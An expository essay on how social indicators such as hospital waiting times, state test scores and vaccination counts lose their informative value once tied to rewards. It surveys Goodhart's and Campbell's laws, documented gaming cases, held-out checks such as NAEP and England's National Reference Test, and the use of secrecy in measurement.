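# Techniques for keeping societal indicators diagnostic rather than targeted

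## How an indicator stops being informative when it becomes a target

A societal indicator is a number people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. For example, they use a crime rate to judge safety, a test average to judge learning, and a survey score to judge wellbeing. People often use an indicator diagnostically, meaning that they read it only to learn how things stand and nobody gains or loses by its value. An indicator becomes a target when its value brings a reward or a penalty to someone who can influence it, such as a bonus for a head teacher or dismissal for a hospital manager. A low place in a published league table can be enough of a penalty, even when no money is involved.

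People who face a target may improve what the indicator stands for, or they may raise the number without making that improvement, which is usually called gaming. The part of a rise that comes from gaming is called inflation. To counter gaming, statistical offices, examination boards and auditors keep a second measure out of the reward system, withhold the content or timing of a measure, rotate or randomize what they measure, have an independent agency do the measuring, send inspectors, or put a legal or organizational barrier (a firewall) between the number and the reward. Which technique is worth using depends on how the indicator goes wrong.

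### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) that the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money followed predictably from incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used that as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could limit money growth if demand was predictable. The Bank lifted them in 1971. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, then grew far faster than the estimated relationship implied, and within a couple of years of Goodhart's estimate the relationship had broken down.

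Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years. Goodhart noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, held up. He made this point in a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes the version in Goodhart's 1984 book, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a rewording from the 1990s. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it.

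In Goodhart's own account, British banks competed harder for deposits once the controls had gone, for ordinary commercial reasons, and that was enough to break the relationship without any cheating. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, was describing something closer to misconduct. In the mid-1970s he proposed what he called pessimistic laws: the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

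Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of it is good. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the voting figures. He thought this was reasonable, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little. He also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's study of American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The department's figure became less informative, and the courts also handed out worse justice, a kind of damage that Campbell's account adds to Goodhart's.

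### Targets, rankings and intelligence

The pressure on an indicator depends on how it is used. *Public Service Management by Numbers* (Hood, 2007) distinguishes between using numbers as targets, as rankings and as intelligence. According to a Business of Government (2013) summary of Hood's later work, a target is a minimum threshold, a ranking compares units with one another, and intelligence is background information for policymakers, managers or service users.

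A threshold gives people who are already above it no reason to do better (a threshold effect). If this year's result sets next year's threshold, they also have a reason to hold back (a ratchet effect), which is why Soviet factory directors aimed to beat the plan by a little and never by a lot. Rankings avoid both problems, since there is always someone to overtake, but they still encourage people to neglect whatever the ranking leaves out. Using indicators only as intelligence, or background information, creates the least distortion, but critics object that managers can ignore it.

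Hood's "intelligence" is the same as diagnostic use. His "target" is narrower than the sense defined above, which also covers a ranking that can get a manager fired. Anyone protecting an indicator should treat such a ranking as a target.

### The English health service under star ratings

England's hospital star ratings in the 2000s combined the threshold and the ranking. From 2001 the Department of Health graded hospital trusts, the public bodies that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, from zero to three stars, and it later graded ambulance and other trusts too. Each grade drew on about 50 measures but depended mainly on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. Newspapers printed the results, and six of the twelve hospitals that got no stars in the first year lost their chief executives. Gwyn Bevan, who had been involved in developing the ratings, and Hood called the regime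 "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved greatly. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows that 67,000 patients in England had been waiting more than twelve months for planned hospital admission in March 1998, while hospitals reported only 24 in March 2005. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

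England had star ratings and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not, which makes the four countries a rough natural experiment. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for admission, while 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long. Star ratings introduced thresholds, publicity and threats to managers' jobs all at once, so nobody can separate their effects.

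The ambulance services allow a closer comparison because all four countries adopted the same target, though with different deadlines for meeting it. Crews were to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 English trusts met the target in 2000–01, before star ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same deadline as England but no ranking. Its service never reached 75%, and the Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%, which the service also missed.

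Some of the improvement in English ambulance response times was false. If nobody interferes with the records, the number of calls should decline gradually as response times get longer, with some noise but no sudden change at eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, plotted the times for all English ambulance services and found that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand. The typical sign was too many calls just under eight minutes and too few just over. To test the suspicious cases, analysts fitted a regression to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared that with the number recorded. Most of the gaps they judged significant were too large to be due to chance. One trust had a spike at every full minute because staff were rounding the times, not gaming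 them.

Other problems did not show up in the distribution of response times. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls they put in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms graded calls according to whether a crew could arrive in time, but the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. Some trusts were also alleged to have moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where the eight-minute target is easier to meet. Less urgent calls counted for much less in the ratings, and the number of trusts that met the older 14- or 19-minute standard for them fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05.

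Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Eye clinics in Bristol met the target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years.

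Bevan and Hood concluded that when a trust reports success, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened. Performance may be good in every area. It may be good where there are targets but unacceptably poor elsewhere. The trust may have met the target by acting against the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden this by exploiting loose definitions or inventing data.

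### Three ways to spoil an indicator

An indicator can become less informative in three ways when it is made a target. People can falsify the record, shift effort from what the target leaves out to what it covers, or find a way to raise the indicator without affecting what it was meant to measure.

Take an invented ambulance service that gets 1,000 category A calls a month and reaches 600 of them within eight minutes. A year later it reports 750, a rise from 60% to 75%. Perhaps it bought vehicles and matched its shifts to demand, in which case all is well. But any of the following would produce the same report:

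- Staff retype 150 times of between eight and nine minutes as 7:59. Patients wait as long as they did before, and the true share is still 60%.
- Managers take crews off less urgent calls. The crews really do reach 150 more category A patients in time, while 400 less urgent callers wait an hour longer than they used to.
- The service recruits volunteers who live near the callers and carry no defibrillator. A volunteer's arrival stops the clock, so 150 more calls count as on time and every entry in the log is accurate. The defibrillator still arrives when it always did.

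With the retyped times and the volunteers, all 15 percentage points are inflation. With the moved crews, it depends on what the indicator is supposed to show. The 75% figure is correct as a measure of how fast help reaches people in mortal danger, but much too favorable as a sign of how well the ambulance service is doing. People who disagree about whether an indicator is inflated often disagree about what it is supposed to show, so publishers should write that down beforehand.

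A check that catches one of these can miss the others. An auditor who compares the log with telephone and vehicle records will find the retyped times but will not object to the volunteers. The moved crews show up in figures on less urgent calls. Detecting the use of volunteers requires a measure of results, such as how often a patient's heartbeat returns after a cardiac arrest, which is why Bevan and Hamblin wanted such a measure alongside response times. Cases can also fall between categories. Regrading a call after the crew has arrived is falsification where firm rules define category A, but closer to a bypass where the rules leave the definition to local judgement, as the English rules did.

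Roughly, the techniques line up with the three ways like this:

| Technique | Falsified records | Effort moved to the target | Action that bypasses the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out second measure | Yes, if someone else collects it | Only if it covers the neglected work | Yes, unless the same action raises it too |
| Undisclosed measure | Partly | Yes, since people cannot tell what is safe to neglect | Partly |
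| Rotation and randomization | Partly, through surprise checks | Yes, if the rotation covers enough | Partly |
| Independent statistical agency | Yes, if it collects the data itself | No | No |
| Inspection and qualitative audit | Yes | Yes, if inspectors look beyond the target | Yes, though slowly and at a price |
| Firewall between measurement and reward | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive |

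The firewall looks best in the table because it addresses the motive to game the indicator. It is also the technique that gives up any benefit of the reward, and in England that benefit seems to have been large.

### What targets achieved all the same

The evidence of gaming in England is far too limited to account for the whole improvement. The Commission estimated that "corrections" to ambulance times raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while gains since 1999 were as high as 20%. That estimate covers only altered times, and the loose definition of category A remains a larger concern. In A&E, the official share of patients seen within four hours in 2004–05 was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a separate survey said they had been seen in that time. Faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. But the survey figure had also risen, from 69% two years earlier,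 so performance probably did improve, although the official figure was probably too high.

Bevan and Hood, who did more than most to document the gaming, report that the Audit Commission made spot checks at 55 trusts and concluded that errors did not undermine the national trends. They add that nobody would want to return to the waits that came before targets. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues challenge the pessimists most directly. They compared England with Scotland and found that waiting had fallen, but did not find the gaming that critics had predicted. Such a search can only find gaming that shows up in the researchers' data, and the Bristol eye clinics show what those data can miss. Still, they searched systematically, and most of the evidence on the other side was not gathered that way. Bevan and Hood themselves say that gaming came to light haphazardly, through particular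 inquiries and anecdotes, because nobody audited the performance data systematically.

Bevan and Hamblin also describe evidence on what happens when a number carries no stakes. In an experiment by the health researcher Judith Hibbard and colleagues, a report ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin on quality of care. The researchers publicized some hospitals' results widely, sent others theirs in private, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They did so for their reputations rather than to keep their patients, since their managers expected no loss of market share and none followed. Scotland had published clinical outcomes for years in a form designed to avoid embarrassing anyone, and evaluators found that hospital staff rarely used them.

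Removing the stakes from an indicator has a drawback. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that people are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously if they have no reason to game it. They want defences against gaming built in from the start. Bevan and Hood had called for an independent body to audit performance data, and for less predictable assessment. The evidence indicates that waiting times in England did fall, though probably by less than the official figures showed, and that performance suffered in some areas that were not measured.

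### When the damage is mild and when it is severe

England looks like a case of moderate damage, and recent mathematics helps to explain why damage is moderate in some cases and ruinous in others. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal. Optimizing the measure means keeping only the options with the highest $M$, such as the top tenth or, with stronger optimization, the top hundredth. They ask what happens to $G$ among the remaining options, and whether $M$ still helps to tell good ones from bad.

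It depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors turn up.

- If goal and error both follow the normal distribution, large errors are very rare. The correlation between measure and goal shrinks as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. With an error a tenth as variable as the goal (in standard deviations), there is no serious trouble until someone keeps fewer than about one option in $10^{21}$.
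- If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stops. Further selection is useless and also harmless.
- If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are fairly common, the goal improves, peaks and then falls, until the selected options are no better on average than ones picked blindly.

The last result arises because, when huge errors are common and huge successes are impossible, an extraordinary score mostly reflects an extraordinary error. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on selectivity that depends on $\rho$, the correlation between measure and goal over all the options. Keeping a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. The limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would consider very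 high, and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead classify cases by where the goal ends up. In their benign form, the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The same case can therefore have different labels in the two papers. The normal-distribution case is "very weak" in the first and benign in the second. Independent power-law error with a bounded goal is strong in the first but weak in the second, because the goal falls only to its average.

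The 2025 paper mainly aims to drop the assumption of independence. With normal distributions, the outcome is still benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest, and optimization then drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, a somewhat lighter tail makes this happen faster, because in their construction a large error of a given size then goes with an even lower value of the goal.

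These models describe choices from a fixed set of options, but hospitals under pressure invent new ones, so the thresholds don't transfer directly to a league table. They do suggest two questions to ask about an indicator. The first is how large a jump someone could produce without improving anything. A badly synchronized clock shifts a response time a little, but a person who retypes the time can make the error as large as necessary. The English ambulance target probably limited the harm because it was a threshold, so a trust that had reached 75% gained little by faking 90%. A ranking that rewards only the top few places has no such stopping point. The second question is who has most reason to produce the jump. Under star ratings it was the trusts closest to a zero rating, so the largest errors may well have occurred where real performance was worst, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case.

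## Keeping a second measure out of the reward system

The patient survey that cast doubt on England's official A&E figure worked as a held-out measure, a second measure of the same thing that carries no reward and is used to check the first. Hospital managers had little reason to game the survey because no reward or penalty depended on it. Crime surveys provide the same kind of check on police records.

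The check works better with changes than with levels. Suppose that over some years the target rises by $\Delta T$ and the held-out measure by $\Delta H$. If $\Delta G$ is the real improvement, $I$ the inflation of the target, and $D$ any change in the held-out measure's own error, then

$$\Delta T = \Delta G + I, \qquad \Delta H = \Delta G + D, \qquad \Delta T - \Delta H = I - D.$$

A constant error in the held-out measure cancels out. Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but as long as they try equally little every year, the difference between the rises in the two measures still equals the inflation. The method fails if $D$ is large or if the two measures don't track the same $G$.

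### Setting up the check

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a second measure of the same thing, but not a near copy of the first. A near copy will go up with the same tricks.
2. Draw a random sample from everyone the indicator is supposed to describe, including people the official measure leaves out.
3. Have outsiders administer it, since a teacher or manager whose results are in question has a stake in the answer.
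4. Publish no result for any single school, hospital or district. Nobody can then reward or punish a unit for its score.
5. Repeat the measurement and compare its trend with the official one in a common unit. Pass rates are a poor choice, because a pass can be harder on one test than on the other.

Matrix sampling helps with the first and fourth steps. Each person answers only part of the question pool, and analysts combine the answers to estimate how the whole population would do. England's National Reference Test, for example, spreads 200 marks' worth of questions across eight 50-mark booklets, with every question appearing in two of them. Each student takes one booklet, a quarter of the pool, in one hour.

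Since some booklets are harder than others, analysts can't compare raw scores directly. They use item response theory, which places the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student on one scale. In the simplest version of the theory, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$. Analysts use questions that appear in more than one booklet or year to put all the results on the same scale.

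A teacher drilling students for such a test would have to cover a much larger pool of questions than for an ordinary one-hour paper. A school's result would also rest on a couple of dozen students who had answered different questions, which is too little evidence to justify a bonus or a dismissal. The disadvantage is that this held-out measure can show that scores are inflated across a state or country, but not which schools inflated them.

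### The Texas comparison

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions after each sitting and wrote new ones in much the same format for the next year. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

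The federally run National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was already testing samples of students in Texas. It uses matrix sampling, has trained administrators give the test instead of classroom teachers, and reports no scores for students, schools or districts. The separation was not perfect, because the administrators in the state samples could be local school district staff.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test and NAEP in standard deviations, dividing each rise in the average score by the spread of students' scores. For comparison, they note that small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for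 white students and 0.15 for students of color, and most of that matched a national improvement. If the NAEP gains accurately reflect how much reading improved, more than half of the rise on the state test was inflation.

The mathematics results were more mixed. Fourth-grade NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national trend, so Texas children probably did get better at mathematics. Scores on the state test rose much more. In eighth grade, the NAEP gain was only slightly larger than the national one, while the gain on the state test was very large.

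The two tests also showed opposite trends in inequality. On NAEP, the gap between white and black students in fourth-grade reading widened slightly from 1994 to 1998, when it was a full standard deviation. On the state test, the gap shrank to about half that size. Part of the shrinkage may have occurred because the state test was easy, so students who already got nearly everything right had little room to improve. But such a ceiling also holds down the average gain, so without it the gains on the state test would have exceeded those on NAEP by even more.

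The mathematics comparison, unlike the reading comparison, uses mismatched periods. NAEP tested mathematics in 1992 and 1996, while the state scores run from 1994 to 1998, so the periods overlap by only two years. Half of the NAEP period came before Texas had fully introduced its test. Linton and Kester (2003), in *Exploring the Achievement Gap Between White and Minority Students in Texas*, avoided this problem for eighth-grade mathematics by using 1996 and 2000 scores for both tests. White and black students again made substantial gains on the state test but very slight ones on NAEP. Only Hispanic students' gains were consistent across the two tests.

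Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the extra tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. Yet a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the extra tests (correlations between −0.07 and 0.21). This part of their work has held up less well, and Klein and colleagues warned that the 20 schools were not representative.

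In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence repeated the comparison with 258 schools and over 74,000 students in one large district that also gave the Stanford-9, a commercial test with few consequences. He found that school averages on the two tests had correlations of about 0.8. Two of the three extra tests in the earlier study had been science tests, and Lorence points out that Texas elementary schools had emphasized science less than reading and mathematics.

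His reply rebuts the 20-school result fairly convincingly but does not address the trends. If every school's average on the state test were inflated by 0.3 standard deviations, the test's correlation with the Stanford-9 would not change, because the schools would still be in the same order. Lorence writes that his paper does not investigate whether the rise in scores was real. A measure can therefore still rank schools well after it has become misleading about progress, so a high correlation does not rule out inflation.

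### What a divergence can mean

Klein and colleagues quote a warning from the testing specialist Robert Linn that a divergence between NAEP and the state test does not prove that NAEP is the accurate one. The tests may cover different things. If Texas teachers worked hard on skills in the state curriculum that NAEP barely covers, students could have made real gains that NAEP could not detect. Lorence adds other differences that NAEP's governing board had listed, including who takes each test, how questions are set and how hard students try.

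Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, tested the first explanation with data on individual questions. Differences in the skills tested and in format accounted for the extra fourth-grade gain on the Texas test, but not for the eighth-grade trend. He also found considerable score inflation in several other states with quite different tests, so a quirk of the Texas test is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

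How to interpret the fourth-grade result depends on what the state test was meant to measure. Suppose teachers moved lesson time to the skills on the test, and students improved at exactly those skills. If the test was supposed to show mastery of the Texas curriculum, a state official could fairly call that success. If it was supposed to show how well children handle mathematics in general, the same gain was partly inflation. Jacob's data can show where the extra gain occurred, but not which purpose the state intended.

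Agreement between two measures is not conclusive either, because some tricks raise both, such as keeping weak students from being tested. *Accountability Texas-style*, a study of a large urban district, found that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test through special-education and language exemptions and missing scores. Their gains did not show up on the low-stakes Stanford-9, which exposed the problem. But Klein and colleagues note evidence that Texas was also excluding more students with disabilities, holding more students back and losing more to dropout. All of this could have raised the state's NAEP average too, so even its modest NAEP gains may be somewhat inflated.

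### Vaccination and enrolment counts that brought in money

The timing of a divergence can help distinguish inflation from a difference in content. If two measures start to diverge when money becomes tied to one of them, a difference in what they cover is a poor explanation on its own. Texas doesn't offer a clean test of this because the state test was already high-stakes when the comparison began, but foreign aid offers a better one.

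From 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi paid poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Governments took the number from clinic records. The payments did not depend on household surveys, which measured the same thing by asking mothers and looking at vaccination cards.

Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used surveys to estimate coverage in 193 countries and compared the estimates with official reports. In the 51 countries that Gavi paid, officials reported 13.9 million additional immunized children up to 2006. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million based on the survey count.

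When comparing official figures with surveys, changes in the gap between them matter more than its size. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) reports that official worldwide coverage rose from 81% to 90% after Gavi's launch in 1999, while coverage in the surveys rose from 69% to 74%. The official figure was already 12 points above the surveys when the payments began, so money from Gavi cannot explain most of the gap, but it might explain the roughly four points by which the gap grew. After allowing for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, Lim and colleagues found that the payments were associated with a significant widening of the gap.

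Economists at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, objected mainly to treating the surveys as the truth. In *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008), Ruth Levine argued that mothers forget doses while clinics overcount them, so the true figure probably lies between the two. In *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), a colleague pointed out that eight of the paid countries had reported smaller gains than the surveys implied. Officials seeking more money would not underreport gains, but a poor record system might. These are good objections to the exact dollar figure, but they don't explain why the gap should widen when the payments start.

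A later study suggests that money played a smaller part. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, reasoned that if payments had corrupted the count, official figures should be most inflated for DTP3, the vaccine that had earned them. They compared 71 surveys with official figures for children in the 2009–2013 cohorts. The official figures were higher by a median of 26 to 30 percentage points for every vaccine studied, including 27 points for DTP3.

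These gaps are so large partly because Dolan and MacNeil counted only doses that an interviewer could verify on a card, and many families have no card. Still, most of the excess in official figures seems to come from something that affects all vaccines alike, such as a wrong estimate of the number of children in the country, though health workers who padded one column of a register may have padded the others too. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also found that Gavi's payments biased official figures upward. They estimated an overstatement of 5 percent across 41 African countries, which seems to fit Dolan and MacNeil's results better than the idea that payments caused the whole gap.

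Sandefur and Glassman found a larger effect in schooling. Several African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil, which gave head teachers a reason to report more pupils. According to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, official enrolment exceeded the household-survey figure by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Across 46 surveys in 21 African countries, official data overstated the growth in enrolment by 3.1 points, about a third, and the bias was absent outside Africa.

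Governments misreported vaccinations to a foreign donor, whereas schools misreported enrolment to their own government, which then planned and budgeted on the wrong numbers. A ministry therefore needs a held-out measure for its own purposes, even when no donor asks for one.

Surveys can be poor checks, however. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists seven countries where surveys disagree badly with one another. In Nigeria, surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2011 put coverage with three doses at 35%, 68% and 45%. Two surveys of the same cohort of Pakistani children found 65% and 81%. In all six countries that had both, surveys designed for the immunization programme gave higher coverage than general household surveys. The years and methods differ, so this isn't proof of bias, but it is a reason to follow the third step of the procedure and ask who runs the survey.

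Somebody also has to pay for the check, and the people whose figures it tests have little reason to do so. Many of these comparisons depend on the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that the US government funded for about 40 years. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that the government abruptly ended a $236.8 million contract in early 2025, which halted more than two dozen surveys. The US education statistics agency, which runs NAEP, has also had staff cuts. A $39 million grant from the Gates Foundation has saved part of the survey programme, and PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) counts 15 surveys under way. The grant ends in 2028, and nobody has yet agreed to take over the funding.

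### England's National Reference Test

Texas and Gavi's critics used checks that existed for other reasons, but England built one for the purpose. Students in England take GCSE exams at 16, graded from 9 (the best) to 1. When marks on a GCSE paper go up, the exams regulator, Ofqual, has to judge whether students know more, the paper was easier, or teachers had learned what to expect. Since 2017, Ofqual has had the National Reference Test to help it make that judgment.

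The National Foundation for Educational Research runs the National Reference Test for Ofqual each February and March. Ofqual's guide for schools, *The National Reference Test* (2026), calls it "no-stakes" because there are no results for students or schools and nobody uses it to hold a school to account. The researchers select schools by size and past GCSE results, then pick students at random within each school. In 2026, about 350 schools took part in each subject, and 6,757 students completed the English test and 6,899 the mathematics test.

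To make the scores meaningful, the researchers tied them to the 2017 exams. That year, 70.7% of students got at least a grade 4 in mathematics, so the score that 70.7% of the 2017 sample reached or exceeded became the grade 4 standard. In later years the researchers estimate how many students reach the same standard. Burge and Benson (2026), in *National Reference Test results digest 2026*, report ten years of results, of which these are the most important:

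| Year | Took the test, English / maths | English, grade 4 or above | Maths, grade 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% / 88% | 69.9% | 19.9% |
| 2018 | 84% / 84% | 69.3% | 21.6% |
| 2019 | 85% / 86% | 66.0% | 22.6% |
| 2020 | 85% / 86% | 68.3% | 24.4% |
| 2021 | 79% / 80% | 67.6% | 21.9% |
| 2022 | 81% / 80% | 65.8% | 21.2% |
| 2023 | 81% / 81% | 66.1% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 81% / 82% | 65.1% | 22.3% |
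| 2025 | 81% / 83% | 66.9% | 22.2% |
| 2026 | 81% / 82% | 66.1% | 23.9% |

The test aims for a margin of error of at most 1.5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. A comparison of two years contains the error of both, so its margin of error is larger. A margin of 1.5 points corresponds to a standard error of $1.5/1.96 \approx 0.77$. If the errors in the two years are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.77 \approx 1.08$, and the estimates must differ by $1.96 \times 1.08 \approx 2.1$ points to be distinguishable at 95% confidence.

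Even a true change of 2.1 points would go undetected half the time, because the estimated change is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A change must be about $(1.96 + 0.84) \times 1.08 \approx 3.0$ points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Burge and Benson also apply a stricter threshold because they test three grades at once, which raises the two figures to about 2.6 and 3.5 points.

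If gaming inflated exam results by half a point a year, the test would take about six years to detect it reliably. More schools would help, but halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many, or about 1,400 per subject.

### The 2026 decision on mathematics grades

For nine years Ofqual published the National Reference Test results without using them to change any grades, but in August 2026 it told exam boards to take them into account in GCSE mathematics. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) explains that the boards set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have because the share of students at the grade 7 standard had risen significantly since 2017. This slightly increased the number of higher grades, according to Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026).

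The rise since 2017 is four points, well beyond the margin of error. But starting from 2017 makes the improvement look larger, because scores usually dip when a new exam is introduced and then recover. Ofqual declined to act on the 2019 results for that reason. It also reports that the share has risen by 1.3 points since 2019, by which time it expects the recovery had ended. Given the margins of error for those two years, a difference of less than about 1.8 points could easily be chance. The 2026 figure is also below the 2020 one. The case for a real improvement is reasonable, but weaker than the four-point rise suggests.

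Ofqual did not adjust English grading because it saw no clear and sustained trend. That is debatable, because the share of students at the grade 4 standard has been at least three percentage points below its 2017 level in every year since 2022. This fall looks at least as sustained as the rise in mathematics, so Ofqual may not have treated rises and falls alike, although it says it wants to.

The best reason for caution is that students may be trying less hard. In a short questionnaire after the test, students in 2026 reported less effort, less preparation and less concern about how they did than those in 2017. Klein and colleagues had assumed that low effort on NAEP would stay about the same from year to year and so would not distort trends. In England effort changed, so $D$ is no longer zero. Ofqual's modelling suggests that lower motivation explains part of the fall in English scores but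 not most of it. Falling effort would also push mathematics scores down, so it makes their rise more believable.

Falling participation could distort the results in the other direction. In 2017, 88% of the selected students took the test, compared with 81% in English and 82% in mathematics in 2026. Most of the missing students were ill or had permission to be away, but head teachers had withdrawn 11% of the absent students in each subject, a larger share than the year before. If, for illustration, absent students were 15 percentage points less likely to reach grade 7 in mathematics than those who sat the test, the sample would overstate the true share by 1.8 points in 2017 and 2.7 in 2026. Lower participation would then account for 0.9 points of the four-point rise.

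Ofqual normally checks for such bias using students' primary school results, but this cohort had none. Instead, it compared the participating schools' past GCSE results with the national profile and found no difference large enough to explain the changes in scores. This check can show whether the participating schools were unrepresentative, but not whether the weaker students within each school stayed away.

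The test now carries some stakes because it can move grades, but a single school has almost nothing to gain from gaming it. If one school in 350 raised its own share at grade 7 by ten points, the national estimate would rise by about 0.03 points, and every other school would share the benefit. A national campaign to prepare students for the test could distort the trend, which depends on questions that are reused from year to year. In 2026 the researchers stopped using two English questions to link the years. Markers had applied a different standard to one of them, and events in the news may have influenced students' answers to the other. A leaked copy of the booklet could do far more damage than a news story.

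## Not disclosing what is measured

England's National Reference Test reuses some of its questions, so it works only as long as schools don't know those questions. That makes it an undisclosed measure as well as a held-out one. An undisclosed measure, such as an ordinary exam, can carry a large reward because people don't know exactly what to game.

### What a measurer can hide

A measurer can hide the questions, the sample, the timing, the formula, or the fact that anyone is measuring at all. Each of these prevents some kinds of gaming and leaves others open:

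| What is hidden | What people can't do | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or items | Prepare only what will come up | Learn the usual style of question, or get hold of a copy |
| Sample of people, shops or places | Coach, bribe or favour the few that count | Buy the list from someone who does the fieldwork |
| Timing | Tidy up just before the visit | Keep up appearances all year, if that is cheap |
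| Formula | Work only on the parts with the most weight, or stop just past a threshold | Improve whatever is cheapest and likely to count |
| Existence of the measure | Aim at that measure at all | Game the measures they know about |

Hiding the existence of a measure prevents the most gaming, but it also stops the measure from improving behaviour, because people can't respond to a measure they don't know about. Even hiding only the questions can reduce effort.

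### When secrecy makes people do more, and when less

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the economist Edward Lazear explained this effect by comparing students facing exams with drivers facing traffic police. If a city has few police officers and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of being caught is so low that drivers may speed everywhere. If the city announces the locations, drivers will at least slow down there.

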